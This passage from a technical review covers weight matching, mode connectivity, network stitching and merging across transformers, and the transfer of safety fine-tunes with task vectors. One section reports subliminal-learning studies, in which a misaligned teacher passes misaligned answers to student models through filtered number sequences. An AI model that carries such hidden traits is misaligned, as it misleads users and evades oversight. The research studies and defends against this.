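Reordering units is not enough to align transformers, because their residual stream allows any rotation. Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to include these rotations. They collect all the weights that read from or write to the stream into one matrix per model, $R_A$ and $R_B$, and choose the rotation $O$ that minimises $\lVert R_A-R_BO\rVert$, which has a closed-form solution. To pair attention heads, they compare the products of the query and key matrices and of the value and output matrices, because these products stay the same under the changes allowed inside a head. They match feed-forward units as in Git Re-Basin. Each match depends on the others, so they repeat the procedure until it settles, which took about five rounds on small vision transformers.

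Learned matching starts from this solution and improves it with the task loss. Each step picks a $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6, mixes $A$ with the transformed $B$, and computes the mixture's loss on a batch of training examples. It then adjusts the transformation to lower that loss and replaces the adjusted transformation with the nearest permutation or rotation, so the transformed $B$ still computes the same function as the original.

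Theus and colleagues tested these methods on six-layer vision transformers and on two six-layer language models with the GPT-2 architecture, all trained from scratch. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
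| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the vision transformers, the barrier disappeared. For GPT-2, the remaining barrier of 0.41 means that the typical probability of the correct next token is about a third lower than expected, but without matching it was 77 times lower. The rotation also matters a lot. On CIFAR-10, weight matching with a rotation and no data did better than learned matching that could only reorder the stream.

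The method can also connect models of different widths, because one can embed a narrow stream in a wider one without changing what the model computes. Theus and colleagues matched vision transformers with streams of 256 and 512 numbers. The loss rose noticeably for mixtures close to the narrower model, but there was no barrier for mixtures weighted towards the wider one.

### Pretrained models

Li and Shen applied these ideas to published models that other teams had trained at full scale. Their method, dual learned matching, differs from learned matching in three ways. It keeps the permutations from weight matching fixed, also trains the changes allowed inside each attention head, and transforms both models instead of one.

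Transforming both models (dual matching) gives no more freedom than transforming one. If we rotate $A$'s stream by $G_A$ and $B$'s by $G_B$, we can undo $G_A$ throughout the mixed network without changing its function. This leaves $A$ as it was and $B$ with a single combined rotation. Dual matching still gave lower barriers in every test, so the advantage must come from easier training.

In each pair of vision transformers, one model had trained on ImageNet alone and the other had first trained on a larger image collection. For the Pythia language models, one had trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version without duplicates.

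| Pair | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The barrier remained low for larger Pythia models, at 0.19 with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.18 with 6.9 billion. It was 0.55 for two 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on quite different text, the Pile and a collection of educational web pages. For two versions of OLMo-7B, it was 1.53, down from 8.10. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training matter as well as model size, but their experiments don't separate these factors.

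A barrier of 0.66 is sizable for an image classifier. The two ViT-Large models classify 86% and 83% of ImageNet images correctly, and the worst mixture of their weights classifies 69% correctly.

Weight matching produced most of the improvement for the small transformers, but it had almost no benefit here and raised the barrier for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At this scale, nearly all of the improvement comes from training on the task loss, so it is more important to know what that training does.

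### Two networks side by side

Most researchers assumed that width helps by providing more orderings to choose from. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) averaged very wide networks without reordering their neurons, to test whether a low barrier requires any matching at all. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the halfway network lost, averaged over three pairs.

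| Network and data | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The networks were 16 or 32 times the standard width. Results varied a lot between pairs, but good accuracy clearly didn't require reordering, and even random reorderings did little harm. The loss barrier was also small, between 0.01 and 0.09, after the team rescaled the network's output scores by a single number (temperature calibration). Without this rescaling, the halfway network was accurate, but its confidence was far too low.

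This happens because the averaged network contains both originals and runs them side by side. As an idealised case, suppose $A$ uses only the first half of its hidden units and $B$ only the second half, with all other weights at zero. With one hidden layer, the sum of their weights computes exactly the sum of their outputs. Averaging halves both the incoming and the outgoing weights, so the averaged network computes a quarter of that sum. It therefore predicts the same class as an ensemble, in which the two networks run separately and pool their scores.

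Deeper networks behave in this way if each one's weights ignore the other's activations:

$$W_{\ell+1}^{A}\,a_\ell^{B}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{\ell+1}^{B}\,a_\ell^{A}=0$$

Ito and colleagues call this reciprocal orthogonality. If ReLU also acts roughly linearly between the two networks' inputs to each layer, layer $\ell$ of the halfway network outputs $2^{-\ell}$ times the sum of the originals' activations. With four layers, the final scores are a sixteenth of the sum, so they need rescaling. Very wide networks come close to reciprocal orthogonality because their weight matrices effectively use only a few of the available directions. With weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training), the matrices use more directions and averaging fails.

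In November 2026, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, turned this explanation into a method. Weight matching lays similar units on top of each other. Their search instead looks for an ordering $P$ that keeps the two networks out of each other's way, by minimising

$$\lVert W_{\ell+1}^{A}\,P\,a_\ell^{B}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{\ell+1}^{B}\,P^\top a_\ell^{A}\rVert^2$$

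averaged over inputs. For VGG-11 at its standard width on CIFAR-10, the original networks had an accuracy of 86.7%. The averaged network reached 60.9% without reordering, 80.4% with weight matching and 87.0% with the new method. For ResNet-20 at 16 times its standard width, the figures were 91.9% for the originals and 82.8%, 85.3% and 92.0% for the three averages.

Ito and colleagues then merged networks trained on different tasks, one on handwritten digits and the other on pictures of clothing. They added the reordered weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking. The merged network's scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those of an ensemble of the two original networks. Weight matching did worse here than no reordering.

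A network trained on digits and one trained on clothing are unlikely to share representations beyond simple image features, yet their weights combine well. A low loss barrier between two wide networks may therefore show only that the combined network has enough capacity for both sets of features.

### Whether training creates the agreement

Li and Shen interpret their low barriers as a sign that the convergence proposed by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends to the weights. But learned matching uses the task loss, and stitches trained on the task loss have joined networks that had nothing relevant in common. It isn't clear whether learned matching could also produce low barriers between such networks.

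A task-trained stitch can map any well-separated cluster to any target, so it can change what the stitched model computes from the sender's activations. A symmetry leaves each original network's outputs unchanged, however much we train it. It is also more constrained than a stitch. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, an affine stitch at one cut has 16.8 million adjustable parameters, while a rotation has 8.4 million and the same rotation must apply at every layer.

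However, the symmetries preserve the behavior of only the two networks at the ends of the line. They change how the mixtures in between behave, and training selects the symmetries that make those mixtures perform well. The transformations inside the attention heads of Pythia-6.9B add many more adjustable parameters. In principle, training could therefore fit the mixtures to the task without revealing any correspondence that already existed between the networks.

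For the small vision transformers, this probably explains little. Weight matching, which doesn't use the task, had already reduced the barrier from 1.69 to 0.36. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching left its permutations essentially unchanged and made only modest corrections to its rotation. One or two passes through the data were enough when they started from the weight-matching solution, but a barrier remained after 15 passes when they started with no matching. Task training refined a correspondence already present in the weights and could not easily produce one by itself.

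The results for pretrained language models are more doubtful. Li and Shen trained the symmetries on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on held-out text from the same collection. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | The two originals | Nine parts to one | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 17.7 and 17.6 | 13.0 and 13.1 | 22.3 |
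| Pythia-6.9B | 13.2 and 13.0 | 9.7 and 9.8 | 15.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.8 and 11.6 | 9.8 and 10.1 | 51.8 |

After matching, mixtures that consist mostly of one model predict WikiText much better than either original does. Before matching, a nine-to-one mixture of the Pythia-6.9B models had a perplexity of 15 to 16, worse than the originals. Training the symmetries probably caused the improvement by also teaching the mixtures to predict Wikipedia text, which the originals could not learn because their outputs are fixed. If so, the barrier compares mixtures that have adapted to Wikipedia text with originals that have not. For Pythia-6.9B, the loss rises by about 0.48 from the nine-to-one mixtures to the middle, compared with 0.18 from the originals.

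Mixing can improve a network slightly even without such training. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) reported in *BUMP* that accuracy peaks near both ends of the line between the weights of two image networks aligned by weight matching. When the mix was 90% one network and 10% the other, ResNet-20 at 16 times its standard width gained 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, averaged over 50 pairs. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction did not improve accuracy, nor did mixing without alignment. After the researchers removed 95% of the weights, which lowered the networks' accuracy from 94.5% to 74.6%, the gain from mixing grew to about 1.5 points.

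When the mixture corrected one of the nearer network's mistakes, its answer matched the other network's about as often as it matched an unrelated third network's. Kiss and colleagues therefore suspect that the other network provides a useful direction for adjusting the weights, without passing on its particular predictions. But the effect is far too small to explain the language models' results. In the best image mixtures, the loss fell by about 0.01, compared with 0.3 for Pythia-6.9B.

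Li and Shen also tested whether the merged language models keep their other abilities. Pythia-1B correctly answers 84% of the questions in SciQ, a science quiz, while the merged model answers 64%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy falls from 57% to 37%. On PIQA, which offers two answers to questions about everyday physical situations, it falls from 71% to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Li and Shen attribute these drops partly to the small amount of text used to train the symmetries. That may be right, but for now the low barrier holds for Wikipedia text and not for the models' general abilities.

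One useful control would be to match a trained model with a randomly initialised one, or with one trained on unrelated data, and measure how much the mixtures improve over the same number of training steps. Another would be to measure the barrier on text unlike the text used for matching. If the barrier stayed low there, adaptation to Wikipedia could not be the reason.

### Connectivity and stitching can disagree

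Weight matching without task training gives the clearest link between averaging and stitching. In *Mode Combinability*, Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023) aligned ResNet-20s at 32 times their standard width, then joined the lower layers of one directly to the upper layers of another, with no map in between. The combined network worked well whichever layer they joined at. The original networks can therefore be stitched just by reordering units, and the ordering was found without images or labels.

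This also helps rule out the side-by-side explanation for these aligned pairs. If each network's weights ignored the other's activations, the receiver's upper layers could use almost nothing from the sender, and the stitched network would fail. A direct connection that works after alignment is therefore better evidence of matching representations than a low barrier.

Much cruder mixtures of aligned networks can also work. Csiszárik and colleagues chose each individual weight at random from one network or the other, and the worst mixture they sampled was about 4 percentage points less accurate than the originals. But always taking the weight with the smaller absolute value produced a poor network. The networks also don't need to behave identically for a mixture to work well. The two originals gave different labels to a substantial share of the test images, and the mixtures' predictions shifted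 gradually from one network's to the other's.

In the opposite case, stitching works and averaging fails. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two tiny networks that decide whether a point $(x_1,x_2)$, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, has a negative $x_1$ and a positive $x_2$. On this square, both networks compute

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

and answer yes when the result is at least 0. Each has two hidden layers of two units. Network $A$ applies the nonlinear step to $x_2$ in its first layer and to $x_1$ in its second, and network $B$ does it the other way round. Their first-layer activations are

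$$A:\ \big(1-x_1,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)\big),\qquad B:\ \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\ 1+x_2\big)$$

There are only four ways to reorder $B$'s units, and the halfway network is wrong on a quarter of the square with each of them. An affine stitch after the first layer still joins the networks perfectly. It replaces each activation $a$ with $1-a$, so $B$'s upper layers receive $x_1$ and $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ and compute the right output from them. The same stitch works from $B$ to $A$.

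Ordinary training may never produce such a pair, and Ainsworth and colleagues take the example to show that connectivity depends on how training selects among solutions. The example also shows that a barrier between two networks, even one that remains under every possible reordering, doesn't mean their parts are incompatible.

### Whether connected networks rely on the same cues

Stitching did not distinguish a network that recognised digits by colour from one that recognised them by shape. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether the path between two networks' weights reveals such a difference. They call two networks mechanistically similar if their predictions are unaffected by the same changes to the input. A network that relies on shape is therefore not mechanistically similar to one that relies on colour, because changing a digit's colour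 affects only the second network's predictions.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana et al. (2023) trained networks on synthetic images in which an added cue predicted the class. They concluded that two models that are not linearly connected rely on different mechanisms. Curved low-loss paths could still join networks that relied on different cues, which is another reason to treat a curved path as weak evidence that two networks work the same way.

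A barrier, however, is evidence of different mechanisms only if we have good reason to think the matching was adequate. The two tiny networks compute the same function on the whole square, so they respond to every change of input in the same way, yet no reordering connects them. Narrow ResNets trained on the same images also have high barriers after weight matching. These networks may rely on different cues, but the search may equally have missed the right ordering, or the networks may differ by something other than an ordering.

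The converse, that connected networks rely on the same cues, would be more useful for checking a model's safety. The claim by Lubana and colleagues doesn't imply it, and the side-by-side networks suggest that it can be false. Suppose two very wide networks, one that relies on colour and one that relies on shape, merge into something like an ensemble. The ensemble is right on images where colour and shape agree, so the barrier there could be close to zero after calibration. We would have to test the networks on images where the two cues conflict to expose the difference.

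Lubana and colleagues also found that simply fine-tuning a model on new data can fail to remove its reliance on a misleading cue. They proposed a method that uses connectivity to change which cues the model relies on.

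## Runs that share a starting point

Runs with different seeds usually differ in both their starting weights and the order of their data. To find out which difference leads them to different solutions, researchers start two runs from identical weights and change one thing at a time.

### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, designed the experiment that later work builds on:

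1. Train a network for $k$ steps and make two copies of it.
2. Finish training both copies on the same images, but in a different order and with different random alterations to the images.
3. Measure the barrier on the straight line between the two results.
4. Repeat with a larger $k$.

They measured the barrier in error rate instead of loss. They counted two copies as linearly connected if the worst mixture's error was less than 2 percentage points above the two copies' average error.

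| Network and data | Copies connected from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, only LeNet's copies ended up connected. For all the other networks, the worst mixture did no better than guessing. Two runs with identical starting weights can therefore separate just because they see the same images in a different order.

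Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the trend by itself. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full length of training after the split, however late it came. The barriers were indistinguishable from those without the extra training, so the trend depended on the state of the network at the split rather than the time remaining.

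Stitching suggests that two networks can have something in common even when their mixture performs no better than chance. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks that differed in both starting weights and data order, and the stitched models lost at most about 3 points. The early split seems to determine where a network ends up in weight space much more than whether an affine map can connect its layers to another network's.

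### How small a difference is enough

In Frankle and colleagues' design, the two copies see data in different orders throughout training, so it can't show how much of the separation comes from the first few steps. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained two copies on the same images, in the same order and with the same alterations, using computations that always gave the same result. Without intervention, the two networks ended up identical. The researchers then made a single small change to one copy's weights and let both finish training.

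For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the network's starting weights, produced a barrier.

Disturbances in random directions were somewhat less disruptive than ones in the direction of an ordinary training step. At the very start, however, both kinds led to high barriers, so the sensitivity comes mainly from the state of the network. Several changes to the training made it more stable:

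- raising the learning rate more gradually at the start
- using larger batches of images
- making the network wider and shallower, with about the same number of weights

Kwok and colleagues combined the first and third of these, but a barrier remained when they disturbed the network at the start.

They also tried to remove the barriers by reordering units with weight matching, which didn't help. They argue that the two copies really compute different functions, since weight matching usually lowers the barrier between unrelated networks at least a little. Networks with higher barriers also had less similar final representations, as measured by CKA, which supports this. But weight matching removes the barrier only in very wide ResNet-20s, so its failure on this much narrower one is weak evidence that no better ordering exists.

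### What the optimiser changes

The optimiser is the rule that turns the training signal into changes to the weights. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, made training less stable than plain gradient descent. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether different optimisers also lead to different kinds of solution. They compared AdamW, a variant of Adam, with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole.

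Both optimisers continually shrink the weights by a factor that depends on a setting $\lambda$. Earlier theory shows that this limits the solutions on which they can settle:

$$\text{AdamW:}\ \ \max_{i,j}|W_{ij}|\le\frac1\lambda,\qquad\qquad \text{Muon:}\ \ \max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\lVert Wv\rVert\le\frac1\lambda$$

AdamW limits the largest single weight, and Muon limits how much the matrix can stretch any vector. These limits can differ a lot. A $100\times100$ matrix whose entries are all 0.01 has a largest stretch of 1, because it maps the vector of all ones to itself.

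Zhang and colleagues proved that in a wide enough network with one hidden layer, all zero-loss solutions within one optimiser's limit form a connected set, though the paths between them may curve. They also constructed a task for a network with two hidden units in which every path between AdamW's solutions and Muon's passes through a loss of at least 0.5. The choice of optimiser alone can therefore put two networks in regions that no low-loss path connects, at least when the networks are very small.

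The separation may be less severe in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on five text collections and aligned them with learned matching. For pairs trained with the same optimiser, the barrier on the straight line was 0.26 to 0.45 with AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 with Muon. When they also trained one bend in the path, the barrier fell to 0.06 or less for both optimisers. A path with one bend between an AdamW model and a Muon model did about as well, with a highest reported loss of 3.55, compared with 3.51 and 3.48 at its ends. Like other bent paths, this one is only weak evidence that the two models work the same way.

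### Why fine-tunes of one base model stay compatible

A pretrained model is far past the sensitive early phase of training. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning from pretrained weights was usually orders of magnitude more stable than training from random ones. Fine-tunes of the same model also inherit its order of units and rotation of the residual stream, so they start with no symmetries to undo between them.

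A short calculation shows why their weights can often be averaged. Let the base model's weights be $\theta_0$ and those of the two fine-tunes $\theta_0+\tau_A$ and $\theta_0+\tau_B$, and write $f$ for one of the output scores. If we approximate $f$ near $\theta_0$ by a quadratic function of the weights, the mixture's score is

$$f_{\text{mix}}\;\approx\;(1-\lambda)f_A+\lambda f_B-\tfrac12\lambda(1-\lambda)\,d^\top H d,\qquad d=\tau_A-\tau_B$$

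Here $\lambda$ is again the mixing proportion, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score, which measure how sharply it curves. If the fine-tunes are close together, the last term is negligible and the mixture's scores are the weighted average of the two models' scores. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the mixture's loss is no higher than the weighted average of the two models' losses, and there is no barrier.

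For example, suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one leads by 2 in one model's scores and by 0 in the other's. The losses are 0.13 and 0.69, which average 0.41. Halfway between the models, the lead is 1 and the loss is 0.31.

The last term grows with the square of the distance between the fine-tunes, so doubling both weight changes quadruples it. Long fine-tuning should therefore eventually raise the barrier. The term also depends on how sharply the scores curve in the direction of $d$, which may be why Kwok and colleagues found a close relation between weight distance and barrier in image networks but little or none in fine-tuned language models.

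The pretraining matters too, but a better base model doesn't necessarily produce fine-tunes that are easier to combine. An image network fine-tuned from an early checkpoint was less stable than one fine-tuned from the end of pretraining, but language models sometimes showed the opposite. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a language model with many saved checkpoints, to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The checkpoint after 2 million steps gave the highest accuracy (91%, against 84% for the one after 20,000 steps) but also the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on maths problems.

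### Longer fine-tuning with low-rank updates

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (July 2026), Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler tested how long such fine-tunes stay connected. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters separately on maths, code, following instructions, multilingual text and safety. They trained each fine-tune for up to five times as long as it took to reach its lowest loss on held-out examples. The average barrier between pairs rose steadily but stayed below 0.35. A barrier of 0.35 lowers the typical probability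 of the correct token by about 30%, so the fine-tunes became less compatible but remained far from incompatible.

Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the low rank kept the models close to the base model. That is plausible, but they used only one rank and one training recipe, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rank from that of the rest of the recipe.

A moderate barrier also didn't guarantee a good merged model. The accuracy of a simple average of all five fine-tunes fell by 14 to 23 percentage points by the longest training duration. TIES, a merging method that drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts, did best with fine-tunes trained well past the reference duration. The barrier is measured along the line between two models, but the average of five lies on none of these lines and keeps only a fifth of each fine-tune's weight change.

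Horoi and colleagues reported in 2025 that in smaller models of other designs, overtrained fine-tunes made merging worse, even with TIES. Kozodoi and colleagues think their use of a higher rank and larger models may explain the difference.

### A trait that passes through unrelated data

A shared base model also affects what one model can learn from another's output. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a student model on what remained. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often, although its training data never mentioned animals.

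*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, reports a rise from 12% to more than 60% for GPT-4.1 nano. Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. A GPT-4.1 teacher trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, and a student trained on numbers it generated gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls.

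The trait mostly did not pass between different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. The one clear exception was between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. For squared error, the main step is short. Suppose the teacher starts from $\theta_0$ and takes a small training step $\Delta_T$ that lowers its loss on some task. On an unrelated input, its output changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A student that also starts from $\theta_0$ and imitates the new output takes a step in the direction

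$$\Delta_S=J^\top J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta_S^\top\Delta_T=\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

The student's step never goes against the teacher's, whatever the input. The student's loss on the teacher's task also falls, unless the teacher's output on that input is unchanged. A student that starts from other weights has different derivatives, so the inner product of its step with the teacher's can have either sign. The theorem covers a single small step, but real fine-tuning takes many, so the theorem makes the effect plausible without predicting its size.

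*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation based on activations. Adding a steering vector for the teacher's trait to a model helps it predict text from the teacher that is unrelated to the trait, most reliably when the same model wrote the text. Training can then reproduce the vector's effect. Part of the vector's direction seems to be specific to each model. Similarly, steering vectors kept only part of their effect when researchers moved them between model families.

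### Exceptions reported in 2026

The rule is less strict than it first appeared. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which parts of a shared history matter, using small language models with known differences. Some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights did not, so the researchers trained their own. For each condition, the table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the target animal, and the median rise in that probability among those students, in percentage points.

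| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Some preference transferred in every condition, even between Pythia and OLMo, and far more often than chance would produce. A shared base model is not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The Pythia medians may overstate what would happen in practice, because the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

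Sharing only the random starting weights preserved a small part of the effect. This fits the copying experiments, in which networks with identical starting weights diverged when trained on data in different orders. The theorem requires the teacher and student to have the same weights when fine-tuning begins, but these models' weights already differ by the end of pretraining.

Part of the signal may not depend on shared weights. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. The random numbers preserved 40 to 92% of the same-model effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. If two models associate similar numbers with an animal, a preference for it could pass between them even if their internal coordinates don't match.

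Other results also show weak transfer or none between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student did so in 57 to 80%. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student learned to count letters from a Qwen teacher, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the Nemotron model's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

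Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences crossed model families through filtered natural-language text, which can carry far more meaning than numbers. Their own student models also learned readily from other models when trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. These include probabilities for animal names, and when the researchers removed those names, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

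Even when teacher and student share a base model, transfer can fail because of the training settings or the test prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, the best students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers, but with Qwen's usual instruction they did so in only 0.9%. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of low-rank corrections, though Tang and colleagues later observed it with full fine-tuning in Pythia.

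### Three sources of variation

Stitching penalties are hard to compare across experiments. If the penalty is 2 points in one experiment and 7 in another, the networks in the second may have diverged more, the stitching layer may have trained badly, or the researchers may have used a different layer or metric.

We can separate the first two by fitting several stitches to each pair of networks, from different starting points. The total variance of the penalties then splits into two parts:

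$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{penalty})=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\text{pair averages})}_{\text{networks}}+\underbrace{\text{average of }\mathrm{Var}(\text{penalty within a pair})}_{\text{fitting}}$$

Suppose three stitches for one pair of models have penalties of 2, 3 and 7 points, and three for another pair have 2, 4 and 6. Both pairs average 4, so all the variation comes from fitting. Someone who trained only one stitch per pair could have got 7 for the first pair and 2 for the second, and concluded that the first was less compatible. Fitting mattered at least this much in one of Smith and colleagues' noise experiments.

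The average can also mislead if fitting is harder for some pairs than for others. The lowest value for each pair is a better estimate of the penalty, as long as every pair gets the same number of attempts.

Repeating an experiment won't average out the effect of the choice of layer and metric, because that choice isn't random. On ImageNet, Frankle and colleagues' copies of Inception-v3 became connected when measured by test error, but not by training error at any of the splits they tried. Zhang and colleagues' AdamW models had a barrier of 0.44 on WikiText along the straight line and 0.05 along the bent one. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks with no barrier between them had somewhat different representations by CKA. In each case, the result for the same networks depended on how they were compared. Researchers therefore need to choose the layer and metric in advance, or report all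 the ones they tried.

Kwok and colleagues' paired runs would be a good way to study all three sources in one experiment. If neither copy is disturbed, stitching them together amounts to stitching a network to itself, so any penalty must come from fitting. Disturbing one copy earlier and earlier in training, with the fitting procedure unchanged, would show how much the divergence between the networks adds to the penalty. Repeating the series at other layers and with other metrics would show how much the result depends on those choices.

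## Moving a safety fine-tune to another model

A fine-tune amounts to a long list of numbers, one change for each weight of the base model. Researchers call this list the task vector:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$$

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 under the name task arithmetic. Adding a task vector to the base model gives it a skill, subtracting the vector can suppress a behaviour, and several vectors can be added at once. This works when the vectors come from the same base model they are applied to, because the weight at the same position in a different model may have a different function.

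### A misplaced update

The toy networks with two swapped hidden units show what goes wrong. Network $A$ has output weights $(1,-1)$. On the input $(3,1)$, its hidden activations are $(3,1)$, so it outputs 2. If fine-tuning adds $(0,1)$ to the output weights, they become $(1,0)$ and the output rises to 3.

Network $B$ computes the same function as the original $A$, but its hidden activations are $(1,3)$ and its output weights are $(-1,1)$. We can add the update to $B$ as it stands or reorder it first:

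| Update added to $B$ | New output weights | Output on $(3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(-1,1)$ | 2 |
| $(0,1)$, unchanged | $(-1,2)$ | 5 |
| $(1,0)$, reordered | $(0,1)$ | 3 |

The unchanged update strengthens the wrong unit. The reordered one makes $B$ agree with the fine-tuned $A$ on every input. In a deeper network whose layers differ from $A$'s only by the orderings $P_\ell$, the update to the weights leading into layer $\ell$ has to become

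$$\tau_\ell' = P_\ell\,\tau_\ell\,P_{\ell-1}^\top$$

If two models differed only by symmetries, any fine-tune, including one for safety, would carry over perfectly. Separately trained models differ in other ways too, so a transfer between them can only be approximate.

### Fine-tunes of the same base model

When two models come from the same base, their units are still in the same places, and a safety vector needs no translation. It may still interfere with what the target learned in its own fine-tuning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, tried to limit this interference in models specialised in code, maths or medicine. Such models may have lost their safety training or never had any. The method has five steps:

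1. Take a model of the same architecture that refuses harmful requests, and train it on 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers.
2. Subtract the damaged model's weights from the original's. The difference is the safety vector.
3. Scale the safety vector to a tenth of the length of the target's own task vector.
4. In each layer, compare the main directions of the two vectors, and shrink the safety vector further where they overlap.
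5. Add the result to the target's weights.

Step 1 trains a linear approximation of the model, in which a change in the weights produces a proportional change in the output. Earlier research found that task vectors made this way interfere less with one another.

Wu and colleagues tested three models based on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely and, after the slash, the percentage of ordinary test questions it answered correctly. RESTA is a 2024 method that restores safety by plain task arithmetic.

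| | Code | Maths | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | 80.2 / 67.4 | 47.1 / 59.7 | 8.3 / 73.7 |
| With RESTA | 2.0 / 61.6 | 4.2 / 44.3 | 23.3 / 61.7 |
| With EnchTable, feed-forward layers only | 1.9 / 64.4 | 0.6 / 59.6 | 0.2 / 73.8 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the official safety-trained version, gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the harmful requests. EnchTable had a lower rate in all three fields, with little or no loss of ability. RESTA did about as well for code but made the medical model less safe.

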